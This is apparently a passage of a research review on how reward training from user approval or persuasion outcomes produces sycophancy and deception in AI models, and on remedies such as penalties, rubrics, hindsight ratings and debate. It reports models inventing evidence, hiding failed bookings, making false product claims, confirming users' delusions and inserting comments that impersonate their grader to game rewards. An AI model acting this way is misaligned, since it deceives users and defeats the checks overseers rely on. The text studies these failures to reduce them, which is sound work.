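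Some of the trouble started before the update. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a New York Times investigation that ran in The Star, reports that OpenAI's leaders were already receiving puzzling emails in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. A reward added in late April can't explain those conversations, but earlier training on feedback might, because OpenAI said in its first statement that it regularly uses thumbs ratings to train its models.

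The Times, which interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, also gives retention a larger role than the company does. According to an extract in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns, but others overruled it when the A/B test showed that users kept coming back. The Decoder's summary adds that daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success. An OpenAI spokesperson, quoted in the Khaleej Times version of the article, defended tracking return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". People often do return to a chatbot because it is useful, but they also return to one that agrees with them.

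The reporters found nearly 50 cases in which people had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. These cases show how serious the harm could be, but not how often it occurred or what part the reward played in it.

### Changes since the rollback

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but it did not promise to stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

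Later models scored better on OpenAI's sycophancy test, where lower scores are better. GPT-4o scored 14.5, the main version of GPT-5 scored 5.2, and the version that reasons before answering scored 4, according to Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a page that collects benchmark results. A second page, *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence*, gives preliminary results from real use, in which sycophancy fell by 69 percent among free users and 75 percent among paying users.

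Anthropic similarly reported that its Claude 4.5 models scored 70 to 85 percent lower on sycophancy than Claude Opus 4.1, according to a fact-checking note titled *R0057/2026-04-01/C018* (2026). We can't compare the two companies' figures because each company used its own test.

All of these models are more than a year old, so the figures don't show how sycophantic the leading models of late 2026 are. They suggest that companies can reduce sycophancy considerably once they measure it, but they don't show which change in training was responsible. A test aimed at open flattery could also miss the subtler habit that Cheng and colleagues measured, of taking the user's side in a quarrel.

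### Conversations that users rate highly

The most direct evidence on what a thumbs-up rewards in real use comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers looked for conversations that could disempower users by distorting their view of reality, making their moral judgments for them, or taking over their personal decisions and actions. Claude Opus 4.5 rated this potential in each conversation from none to severe, so that no researcher had to read it.

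Severe cases were rare. Potential for severe distortion of reality appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, of moral judgments in about 1 in 2,100, and of actions in about 1 in 6,000. At Claude's rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with the potential for severe distortion of reality. Moderate or severe cases of any kind were more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at roughly 8 percent.

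The distortion most often came from the model enthusiastically confirming what the user already believed, and seldom from invented facts. Some users described everyday events as proof that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them, and Claude replied with words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". Users usually sought this confirmation and built on it. This pattern looks more like the sycophancy in the approval experiments than the fabrication in the courtroom experiments.

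The researchers classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. In all three categories, conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share fell below average when users appeared to have acted on a script from Claude or adopted its moral judgment, to their own detriment, but stayed above average when they appeared to have adopted a false belief.

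Anthropic's summary of the research describes the drop as a reversal, but it results partly from how the research identified these cases. One of the main signs that a user had acted against their own values was a remark such as "I should have listened to my own intuition", and someone who writes that is unlikely to click thumbs-up. People who come to believe something false usually don't know it, so they have no reason to regret it.

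These ratings don't prove that users prefer bad advice, because few users rate anything and the study can't show how the same person would have rated a more careful reply. "Disempowering" is also broader than "dishonest". A user who asks whether to leave a partner and gets a straight answer may rate it highly because it was good, yet the researchers would count it as the model making a value judgment on the user's behalf. The high ratings are worrying for distortion of reality, the category that matters most for honesty.

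The automated ratings are also approximate. More than 95 percent were within one step of a human's rating, but the scale has only four steps, and one step can separate a mild case from a moderate one.

### Whether a preference model corrects the bias

Companies rarely train on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone. They often use a preference model, a reward model trained on comparisons between replies, which may reflect judgments about honesty and safety as well as users' tastes. Sharma and colleagues tested whether one of Anthropic's preference models would discourage disempowering replies. They generated 3,600 conversations that invited such replies and kept the 360 that did so most effectively. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each, and the researchers used the preference model to pick the best reply from batches of increasing size.

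The preference model had learned to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, but when it chose from larger batches, the share of disempowering replies stayed roughly the same. It did not show the bias that the thumbs ratings would suggest. The researchers also simulated a preference model that avoided disempowering replies whenever it could. This model reduced their share, so Sonnet 4.5 had written enough acceptable alternatives for the ordinary preference model to do the same.

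This result suggests that if the main reward is neutral about a behaviour and users slightly favour it, even a small weight on their thumbs ratings could push the model towards it. Nobody has tested this on Claude. Sonnet 4.5 had also finished its training before it wrote these replies, so if Anthropic had used a similar preference model in that training, much of the preference model's influence, good or bad, would already be present in every reply.

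The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025, even though Anthropic says that sycophancy declined from one generation of its models to the next. The share may have risen because more people began to confide in Claude, or because those who did became more likely to rate the conversation. As models make fewer basic mistakes, complaints about those mistakes also make up less of the feedback. A model can therefore become less sycophantic on tests while a growing share of its feedback comes from conversations in which sycophancy does the most harm.

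### What the companies measured

The companies had far more data than the academic researchers, but usually less information about whether a reply was honest or good for the reader.

| Case | Role of the users' signal | Measure of honesty | Measure of users' welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chai | Selected replies | None reported | None reported |
| Meta's ads | Trained the model | None reported | None reported |
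| Meta's hearts | Trained the model, with two other rewards | None reported after training | Safety violations |
| GPT-4o update | One of several changes in training | Tests for deception and hallucination, which didn't normally block a release | Safety tests, including questions about suicide and health |
| Anthropic's study | Ratings studied after the fact | Automated ratings of distorted beliefs | Signs of regret or harm in the conversation |

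Randomised tests such as Meta's are excellent evidence that training on a signal increases that signal. With little extra work, they could also show how the training affects honesty. Han and colleagues had real conversations from three versions of the same assistant that differed only in the weight given to hearts. Checking the factual claims in a few thousand replies per version would have shown whether accuracy fell as the weight rose. That would have revealed more about what these rewards select for than the number of hearts did.

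Commercial interests affect which results become public, but it is hard to say in which direction. Meta published two successes, though Han and colleagues openly reported the goodbyes and the loss of helpfulness. OpenAI explained its failure after millions of people had seen it. A company that noticed such a problem in private would have little reason to disclose it, whether it fixed the problem or decided that the extra usage was worth it.

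Outside researchers are starting to get some access. In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic ran analyses for Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR, each on about 250,000 conversations from April and May. METR's sample spanned a new model's release so that METR could compare usage before and after. Researchers can use conversations like these to measure how often a model flatters people, but they would also need to know what the company rewarded to find out whether the reward caused the flattery.

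## Adding a score for how the outcome was reached

When a developer finds that a reward encourages fabrication, the most direct fix is to keep rewarding the outcome but subtract a penalty when the model misbehaves to reach it. This works only if someone notices the misbehaviour and the penalty is larger than the reward the model gains from it.

### A price for each tactic

Wei and colleagues tried this on their courtroom models, which had learned to invent evidence when the reward depended on the juror's belief. A language model audited each trial for the eleven misaligned tactics on their list, and the reward became

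$$r = \mu_3 - \mu_0 + 0.1\,r_f - 0.3\sum_{k=1}^{11} x_k$$

Here $x_k$ is 1 if the prosecutor used tactic $k$ at any point in the trial and 0 otherwise. As before, $\mu_0$ and $\mu_3$ are the juror's initial and final belief in guilt, and $r_f$ is a score for the required format.

The effect depends on how strong the honest case is. The table gives hypothetical numbers for the stubborn juror, who starts at 0.10, and leaves out the format score.

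| Evidence | What the prosecutor does | Juror's final belief | Reward without penalty | Reward with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Argues honestly | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Strong | Invents one witness | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Strong | Invents two witnesses | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Weak | Argues honestly | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Weak | Invents one witness | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

With strong evidence, inventing one witness no longer raises the reward, because it adds 0.20 to the juror's belief but carries a penalty of 0.30. With weak evidence, it still raises the reward, because it adds 0.50. Even with strong evidence, inventing two witnesses gets a higher reward than arguing honestly, because the second adds no further penalty.

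Fabrication raises the reward if it adds more than 0.30 to the belief that honest argument would achieve. Belief can't exceed 1, so a lie can't raise the reward once honest argument gets the juror to 0.70. The untrained models left the stubborn juror at about 0.59 and 0.47 on average, so a lie could probably have raised the reward in many trials. These calculations assume that the auditor catches every lie. If it misses half of them, the expected penalty falls to 0.15.

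Each further kind of tactic adds another 0.30 to the penalty, so a model does best to pick its most effective one and use it heavily. Penalizing every false claim would remove that advantage, and it would be easy because the auditor already lists them individually. Wei and colleagues tested only the flat penalty per kind of tactic.

### Milder remedies that wore off

Wei and colleagues also tried to prevent the problem without changing the reward. They defined all 42 tactics in the prompt and forbade the eleven misaligned ones. In two further versions, they also trained the model to imitate clean examples before reinforcement learning. To get these examples, they had either the model itself or GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger OpenAI model, argue 200 of the training cases, and kept 614 attempts in which the auditor found no misaligned tactic. The table shows the immediate change in the number of different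 misaligned tactics per trial.

| Remedy | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | −6.2% | −13.8% |
| Instructions and the model's own clean examples | −19.2% | −27.2% |
| Instructions and GPT-5.4-mini's clean examples | −45.1% | −16.4% |

The models then went through 100 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded only belief change, and they soon went back to misaligned tactics. Models that had first imitated GPT-5.4-mini used these tactics somewhat less than models that had not. In some trials, the model acknowledged in its written reasoning which tactics the rules forbade but used them in its argument anyway, so ignorance of the rules was evidently not the main problem.

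Instructions and examples make fabrication rarer at the start of training, but they don't change the reward. If the model still fabricates something and it sways the juror, training makes fabrication more likely again.

### What the penalty achieved

Wei and colleagues trained for 200 steps with the penalty in place. The percentages below appear to compare each model with its state before reinforcement learning. The belief figures in the first row come from the averages for their main experiment, which used a slightly different prompt, so the comparison is approximate.

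| Training | Misaligned tactics, 4B | Misaligned tactics, 8B | Belief change, 4B | Belief change, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | up over 25% | up over 25% | +76% | +132% |
| Penalty | −56.7% | −55.3% | +27.3% | +26.0% |
| Penalty after GPT-5.4-mini's examples | −72.1% | −60.5% | +31.0% | +48.5% |

The penalty clearly works better than instructions, but it also makes the model much less persuasive. Some of that loss is intended, because training on outcomes alone succeeded partly because the model cited evidence that didn't exist.

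The 8B model's results suggest that the penalised models missed some honest persuasion, though it is harder to tell how much. After starting from GPT-5.4-mini's examples, the 8B model ended up both cleaner and more persuasive than with the penalty alone. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen arguments that a model sometimes writes, and a small model may rarely write a good honest one. Examples from a stronger model supply some. The 8B model's own clean examples brought no lasting advantage, which fits this explanation because they contained nothing that it couldn't already write.

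Coercive tactics, such as telling the juror what to conclude, fell more than distortive ones, such as fabrication. A prosecutor can drop "I urge you to update your belief" more easily than an invented witness who supplies missing evidence. The flat penalty may also have made fabrication more persistent, since inventing more after the first time added nothing to the penalty. The reductions wouldn't show this, because they count each tactic only once per trial.

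Teaching the models to recognise fabrications almost perfectly made little difference to their conduct. The fabricated claims were much shorter than the real evidence, at about 10 words against 33, so the test also included real evidence with one detail changed and real evidence in different words, to prevent models from relying on length. The penalised models misbehaved much less but did not become noticeably better at spotting fabrications. A developer who wants to know whether a model will make things up therefore has to look at what it does, because testing whether it can recognise fabrications could mislead in either direction.

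### When the auditor is also the examiner

The Qwen model that served as both juror and auditor also set the penalties, so its double role is a more serious weakness here than in the main experiment. If the prosecutor had learned to write lies that this auditor misses, those lies would have been neither penalized nor counted in the results.

Some evidence suggests that this didn't happen on a large scale. The human reviewers who agreed with 95 percent of the auditor's verdicts looked at some arguments from penalised models. On the six most common tactics, they agreed with 91 percent of the verdicts. However, they saw the auditor's verdict first, and these models were only halfway through their training. The reductions also carried over to the house and nutrition tasks, which Wei and colleagues hadn't trained the models on. A better check would be to have an auditor that wasn't used in training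 mark the same arguments.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) made this kind of check on medical and science questions in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They rewarded a model according to a rubric, a checklist of weighted criteria that another model, the grader, marks as met or unmet. Wei and colleagues' list of tactics is a small rubric with only negative items. Mahmoud and colleagues trained one version of the model with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models from different companies then marked the same answers.

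Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated the share, by weight, of the grader's newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected. With the weak grader, this share rose during training from 39 to 65 percent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 percent on science questions. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while its training score kept rising.

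The graders made three kinds of mistake about equally often. They gave credit for meeting only part of a criterion, for something the answer didn't state, or for a claim that was merely on the right topic. For example, a rubric might require an AI shop assistant to state the refund period and the exceptions, and a careless grader would give credit for the refund period alone. The weaker grader made about seven times as many mistakes as the stronger one, in similar proportions. Using a better grader is therefore worthwhile, though it doesn't eliminate these mistakes.

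### What the list leaves out

Even a perfect grader would score only what is in the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues asked their panel of judges to compare the model's answers from before and after medical training with the strong grader. The judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 percent when they didn't.

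The trained model's answers improved by about one point on a seven-point scale for completeness, but fell by 0.85 points for factual correctness. They were also longer and less relevant. This is probably because 90.2 percent of the rubric's weight was for including things, such as facts, warnings or formatting, and only 8.6 percent was for being correct or leaving things out. A model can score well on such a rubric by writing down everything that might earn a mark. The researchers didn't test this explanation by changing the weights, so it is unproven.

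A rubric for honest selling needs criteria that specify the correct information. A model can meet the criterion "mentions the battery life" by giving a wrong number, but it can't meet "gives the battery life on the product sheet" that way. The second criterion takes more work to check because the grader needs the sheet.

Wei and colleagues' penalty doesn't encourage padding, since it gives no credit for including anything, but it has other gaps. Besides flattery, the 31 permitted tactics include appeals to guilt and fear, and the prompt told the models they could use any of them. A prosecutor penalized for inventing a witness might appeal to guilt instead, and the penalty results would not show the change.

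Several groups are working on better rubrics. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) plants known biases in a grader to study when a model starts to exploit them. The method in *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the checklist at each training step. This may make a model less likely to exploit any one criterion, but it can't add criteria that were missing from the original checklist. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing a rubric's defects before training starts.

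### Filters that taught a subtler tactic

Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations from their thumbs-up experiments and remove harmful ones before training. In the booking setting, this stopped the assistant from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by raising doubts about the trip. It still didn't tell users about the error, and the new behaviour is probably harder to detect, because these users have no false confirmation to discover at the airport.

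The filter was given the error message, which the user couldn't see, and its instructions described hiding errors as an example of deception. Williams and colleagues tried four versions, none of which was clearly the best: a general question about harm, a set of written principles, a harm score from 1 to 5 with a cut-off at 2, and a version that used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do.

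In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the models still learned some harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. This kind of filter doesn't change the ratings of the conversations it keeps. Suppose it removes everything with a harm score above 2. If users like encouragement, the highest-rated conversations left will tend to have harm scores just under 2, and training will make replies like these more common. A penalty that grew with the harm score would at least lower the reward for milder harm too.

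Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data was even less effective. When they made up 75 percent of the data, they still did little to reduce harmful advice in the therapy setting. But they did improve the model's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer who relied on those tests would have concluded that the remedy had worked.

### Scoring what the listener ends up believing

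Since any list of tactics has gaps, another approach is to ignore tactics and measure whether the listener ends up with false beliefs. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, call their measure belief misalignment. Take a list of facts about a house, where $\phi_i$ is 1 if fact $i$ is true and 0 if it is false. Let $b_{0,i}$ and $b_{n,i}$ be the probability that the buyer gives to fact $i$ before the conversation and after the seller's $n$ messages. Then

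$$\text{misalignment} = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_i |\phi_i - b_{n,i}| - \sum_i |\phi_i - b_{0,i}|\right)$$

Suppose a house is quiet but has no garage, and the buyer initially gives each feature a probability of 0.5, for a total error of 1. Over two messages, the seller raises the buyer's probability of a garage to 0.9. The error rises to 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4, so the misalignment is 0.4/2 = 0.2. The seller gets this score even if it never mentioned a garage and only spoke of "plenty of room for both your cars", which a count of false statements could miss.

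The measure has three loopholes. If the same seller also truthfully convinces the buyer that the house is quiet, the error falls back to 0.9 + 0.1 = 1 and the misalignment is zero, although the buyer is still wrong about the garage. Spreading the same deception over twice as many messages halves the score. A seller who says nothing about a leaking roof scores zero if the buyer's beliefs about the roof don't change. Adding up only the errors that increased, without dividing by the number of messages, would close the first two loopholes.

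Twenty people rated 60 simulated dialogues for deception, as a check on whether the measure matches people's judgment. Belief misalignment had a correlation of 0.788 with their ratings. The next best measure, which adds up all changes in the listener's beliefs, towards the truth or away from it, had a correlation of 0.738. The correlations were 0.672 for counting deceptive messages, 0.609 for counting false ones, and 0.584 for a model's rating of deceptiveness. With 60 dialogues, the gap between the top two could easily be chance, but measures of what the listener believed did better than measures of what the speaker said.

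Abdulhai and colleagues then trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to persuade a simulated buyer to view a house. They report 77.6 percent less deception, the drop from 0.49 to 0.11 in the right-hand column below.

| Model or training | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Llama before the researchers' training | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Meta's instruction-trained version | 0.53 | 0.49 |
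| Imitation of filtered dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| KTO, task reward only | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| KTO, task reward and low misalignment | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| PPO, low misalignment | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The trained model's 77.6 percent reduction is relative to Meta's version, and its reduction relative to the starting model is 74 percent. Misalignment can be negative when a conversation brings the listener closer to the truth, but the researchers rescaled it to run from 0 to 1, so both percentages depend partly on the rescaling.

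They also describe the loss in task performance as insignificant, but the task reward fell from 0.53 to 0.40, about a quarter. It isn't clear that honesty caused the drop. The model trained with KTO on the task reward alone also ended at 0.40, lower than before training, so the training itself may have caused it.

For a developer who wants to keep the outcome in the reward, the most useful comparison is therefore between the two KTO runs. Adding the misalignment term reduced misalignment by about a third, from 0.44 to 0.29, without lowering task reward. Imitating filtered dialogues did slightly better on both measures, and it is simpler and cheaper. But training on Wei and colleagues' clean examples also seemed to work until outcome-only training began, and nobody has checked whether these gains would last through such training.

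Telling a model to be truthful was unreliable here too. The instruction seemed to help Google's Gemma 2, whose misalignment on this task was 0.33 with it and 0.48 without it. It didn't seem to help the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which scored 0.75 with the instruction and 0.67 without it.

Like Wei and colleagues, these researchers trained on the same measure they used to judge the result. The buyer was also simulated and trusting, and the data were another model's estimates of the buyer's beliefs. The bigger obstacle for a real shop is that somebody must know the facts and list the ones that matter. A product catalogue would cover the battery life of a pair of headphones, but it wouldn't help much with advice about a quarrel.

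### Credit for each message

Researchers have also added scores for individual messages or for several qualities at once, mostly to make models better at reaching their goals. Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Sotopia-RL*, trained models in a simulation where two characters with private goals talk to each other. After each conversation, a language model gives a score $G$ for how well the character achieved its goal. It also rates how much each message contributed, with a number $A_t$ between 0 and 1. The message's reward is

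$$r_t = G \cdot A_t$$

Credit goes to the messages that seem to have affected the outcome, unlike in outcome-only GRPO. Suppose the bicycle seller gets a goal score of 9, and its false claim "I can't go below $105" has a contribution of 0.9, while its accurate description of the gears has 0.2. The lie earns 8.1 and the description 1.8. More precise credit would stop training from reinforcing lies that didn't help but happened to appear in successful conversations, but it would also make training reinforce effective lies sooner. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a misleading claim may secure a better deal without being a good message.

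In their full reward, the model also rates each message for how much it helps the relationship and how much information it gains. The researchers convert each set of ratings to a scale of 0 to 1 and take a weighted average. The relationship score might discourage bullying, but it might also encourage flattery. The simulation's rubric has seven qualities, including keeping to social rules, but Yu and colleagues chose relationship and information because these helped the characters achieve their goals. The trained model scored 7.17 for goal completion on the hard scenarios and 8.31 on the full set. Yu and colleagues say that using several qualities reduces reward hacking, but a higher goal score doesn't show whether the model lied less.

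*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* describes a cheaper method, PROBE-RPO, that asks the simulated listener directly. After each reply, the program puts three yes-or-no questions to the listener, in a copy of the conversation that the persuader never sees. Has the persuader understood my worries? Is the persuader persuasive? Am I more open to the proposal than before? For each question, the program subtracts the probability of "no" from the probability of "yes", and $B_t$ is the average of the three results after turn $t$. The reward for the turn is

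$$r_t = \frac{B_t - B_{t-1}}{2}$$

In one test, a lab manager tried to convince a senior scientist to repeat an experiment before publishing it. Two turns of questions and general argument had almost no effect. Then the manager proposed a 30-day plan with no forms or committees, and $B_t$ rose from −0.98 to 0.45, which earned a reward of about 0.72. The scientist agreed two turns later.

The total reward adds a score for these steps, weighted at 0.5, to a score for the final decision and another model's score for strategy. A four-billion-parameter model trained on this reward reached full agreement in 52.5 percent of 120 test scenarios. The rate was 35.8 percent when the step score was left out, and 24.2 percent with the decision score alone. Doubling the weight on the steps reduced the rate to 30.0 percent, because the model got better at making listeners feel understood than at getting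 them to decide. Asking open questions raised the step reward most, while spelling out who would do what and when was most strongly associated with agreement.

Some features of this set-up may discourage pressure. The listener has instructions to end the conversation if the persuader keeps pushing without offering anything new, and some listeners resist any attempt to limit their choices. The formula also allows a penalty based on whether the listener feels pressured, but none of the experiments used one. The researchers leave ethical constraints to future work. They checked for reward hacking by seeing whether the strategy score fell as agreement rose, and with a weight of 0.5 it didn't. But the strategy score covers skills such as asking questions and changing approach after a refusal, so a dishonest persuader could score well.

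The trained model improved mainly by offering more concrete plans, which are easy to invent. A promise of 30 days and no committees gets the same reward whether or not the lab can keep it. None of the three questions covers whether the persuader is telling the truth, and the listener would have little basis for judging that, since it knows only its own situation and what it has heard in the conversation.

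## Changing who judges the outcome, and when

A listener who can't tell during a conversation whether a promise is true may find out a month later. Developers could therefore keep people's approval as the reward but change the conditions under which people give it. Researchers have tried delaying the judgment until the consequences are known, giving the model an opponent, and seeking approval from people who disagree with one another.

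### Rating advice after the purchase

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested delayed ratings in a simulated shop like the one in *Machine Bullshit*, where only the assistant can see the products' features. During training, a simulated customer consulted the assistants of two shops and decided what to buy. After a simulator revealed whether the purchase had the feature the customer needed, the customer said which shop had given better service. The researchers trained one assistant on 10,000 of these comparisons and another on comparisons that the customer made before learning the outcome.

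In one example, a customer wants the cheapest television with 8K resolution.

| Television | Price | 8K resolution |
|---|---|---|
| A | $1,860 | Yes |
| B | $1,010 | Not specified |
| C | $1,438 | Yes |

The assistant trained on immediate feedback said that B had 8K resolution, and the customer bought B. The assistant trained with hindsight recommended C. Suppose the customer would at first rate the advice to buy B 5 out of 5, because it seems to save $428, and the advice to buy C 4 out of 5. If B turns out not to have 8K resolution, the rating for the advice to buy B might drop to 1, while the rating for the advice to buy C stays at 4. Training on the immediate ratings would reinforce the false claim, and training on the later ones would reinforce the accurate advice.

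Liang and colleagues measured how well customers did by scoring what they bought. Buying nothing scores 0 and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. Any other purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so C scores 1 and A scores 1,438/1,860, or 0.77. The table shows the results for a Llama 2 assistant trained with PPO, where satisfaction is rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

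| When the customer gave feedback | Immediate satisfaction | Purchase score |
|---|---|---|
| Before the outcome | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by a large model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Only unsuitable purchases score below zero, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71 percent of customers bought a product without the feature they needed. They were almost perfectly satisfied at the time.

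Liang and colleagues then asked 200 people to shop with one of two Llama 3 assistants. Each person had a requirement to meet in one of ten scenarios and could ask about the feature and the price. After deciding whether to buy, they rated the assistant. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, everyone rated the assistant again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product.

| Measure | Assistant trained on immediate feedback | Assistant trained with hindsight |
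|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost the same, so a company that compared these assistants by customer ratings at the end of the chat would have seen no reason to prefer the honest one. The participants spent no money and there were only ten scenarios, but the difference in the second ratings is large.

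### What hindsight misses

Buyers in these experiments learned only about the product they had bought, so an assistant could still mislead them about the alternatives. Liang and colleagues report a case in which a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $770 and $950. The assistant trained with hindsight said that only the $950 model met the requirement. The customer bought it, and would have been satisfied to learn that its racks were adjustable. The researchers describe this as withholding information, but the assistant's statement was false. Customers would discover this if they were also told about the alternatives. When the researchers trained with this fuller information, satisfaction and purchase scores agreed more closely.

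Some people never discover that they were misled. In Anthropic's study of conversations with Claude, users who seemed to have adopted a false belief still gave more thumbs-up ratings than average. Delaying the rating helps these users only if something corrects the belief in the meantime. Delayed ratings also leave out third parties, such as the other person in a quarrel.

The cost of waiting depends on how slowly the consequences appear. Liang and colleagues prove a simple bound. Suppose the benefit in each period counts for $\gamma$ times as much as in the one before. A verdict that covers the consequences up to period $N$ can then misjudge the difference between two pieces of advice by at most a share

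$$\gamma^{N+1}$$

of the largest difference possible. If the periods are months and $\gamma$ is 0.9, this share is 25 percent after a year and 7 percent after two. A customer can check a television's resolution on the first evening, but someone who took advice about a career may need years to judge it. By then, the company will have replaced the model that gave the advice.

It also gets harder over time to tell whether the advice caused the outcome. A television may disappoint because the courier dropped it, and a business may fail for reasons the adviser couldn't have known. Developers would need more ratings to average out such bad luck and see the effect of the advice, but more ratings wouldn't remove a consistent bias. If people tend to defend expensive choices once they have paid for them, later ratings will favour an assistant that recommends expensive products.

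Simulating the consequences avoids having to wait for them. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator's mistakes are less harmful than the customer's, because the simulator needn't be given the conversation, so nothing the assistant says can sway its prediction. The good results with a weaker simulator support this. But the assistant still influences what the customer buys. If the simulator wrongly treats every expensive television as having 8K resolution, training will reward the assistant for recommending expensive televisions. This risk is small in a shop, where a table of features is enough to judge the purchase. With advice about a quarrel, the simulator would have to predict how two people will get on next month, and the assistant could learn to give whatever advice the simulator overrates.

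### Rewards that look ahead in the conversation

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, also reward a reply for what happens later, but only within the same conversation. After each reply, a simulated user continues the conversation for a few turns. If $h$ is the conversation so far, $m$ the reply and $f$ a possible continuation, the reward is the average score over continuations:

$$\text{MR}(m) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\big[R(h, m, f)\big]$$

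The score $R$ combines the success of the user's task with another model's rating of the interaction, and subtracts a penalty for length. A clarifying question does little for the user at the time, but it can earn a high reward if it leads to a better result three turns later.

Wu and colleagues trained a Llama model with eight billion parameters to help with documents, programming and mathematics. Its accuracy on mathematics was 16.5 percent, compared with 12.5 percent for the same model instructed to ask questions. Documents became slightly more similar to the ones users had in mind, while the interactivity score for that task rose from 62 to 92 out of 100. The reward included a rating of interactivity, so the largest gain was in something the researchers had directly rewarded. In a test with 201 crowdworkers writing documents with an AI assistant, the trained model raised satisfaction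 by 17.6 percent and reduced the time they spent by 10.4 percent.

They did not measure honesty. Their reward offers some protection because it compares the final answer or document with a reference, and flattering the user doesn't affect that comparison. Judging outcomes over a long period isn't a safeguard by itself, because a user may keep returning for months to a chatbot that tells them what they want to hear.

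### Training against an opponent

A customer could catch a false claim without waiting if somebody pointed it out. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two copies of a model defend opposite answers before a judge, who can be a person or a weaker model. They hoped lies would be harder to defend than to refute, so training models to win would also make them more truthful. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model tries to convince the judge of an assigned answer, right or wrong. Wei and colleagues' prosecutor, who faced no defence lawyer, was in effect a consultant.

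Khan and colleagues reported in 2024 that judges were more accurate after debates than after a form of consultancy, and that this advantage grew as the debaters became more skilled. They made their debaters more persuasive without training them. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) tested whether training would have a similar effect. Its debaters read a short story and argued over a multiple-choice question about it. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, saw only the arguments and the passages the debaters quoted. Each debater's reward was the judge's confidence in that debater's answer, and the training did not use the correct answers.

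Judges became 4 percentage points more accurate as the debaters improved. Training also made consultants more convincing, but the judge became no more accurate. The table shows the judge's average accuracy over all stages of training.

| What the judge read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two consultants for opposite answers, with separate verdicts averaged | 72% |
| The same two consultants side by side | 75% |
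| A debate | 77% |

Hearing a case for each answer therefore accounted for seven points of the nine-point gap between consultancy and debate. The judge was as accurate after one-turn debates, in which neither side could reply, as after longer ones. The original argument for debate relied on refutation, but these models either refuted each other badly or did it well without persuading the judge.

Training against an opponent did seem to change what the models learned, however. By the end, the debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story as they had at the start, while the consultants apparently quoted less and mostly repeated themselves. Debaters that won more often with the trained judge also won more often with GPT-4o as the judge, and the correlation between the two win rates was 0.98. For consultants the correlation was 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned the weaknesses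 of one particular judge.

### A critic who can also cheat

The strongest recent evidence comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). The Google DeepMind researchers trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems and convince a weaker Gemini model, the judge, that its answers were right. In the debate version, the model being trained also played a critic that argued the solution was wrong. The judge voted eight times. If six votes accepted the solution, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25.

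Without the critic, the solver's accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent and then fell while its reward kept rising. It learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and about 90 percent of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30 percent complete. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed close to that level. Training with the correct answers reached 77.3 percent, so debate closed 45 percent of the gap. The stability matters more than the modest two-point gain, because a developer without the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

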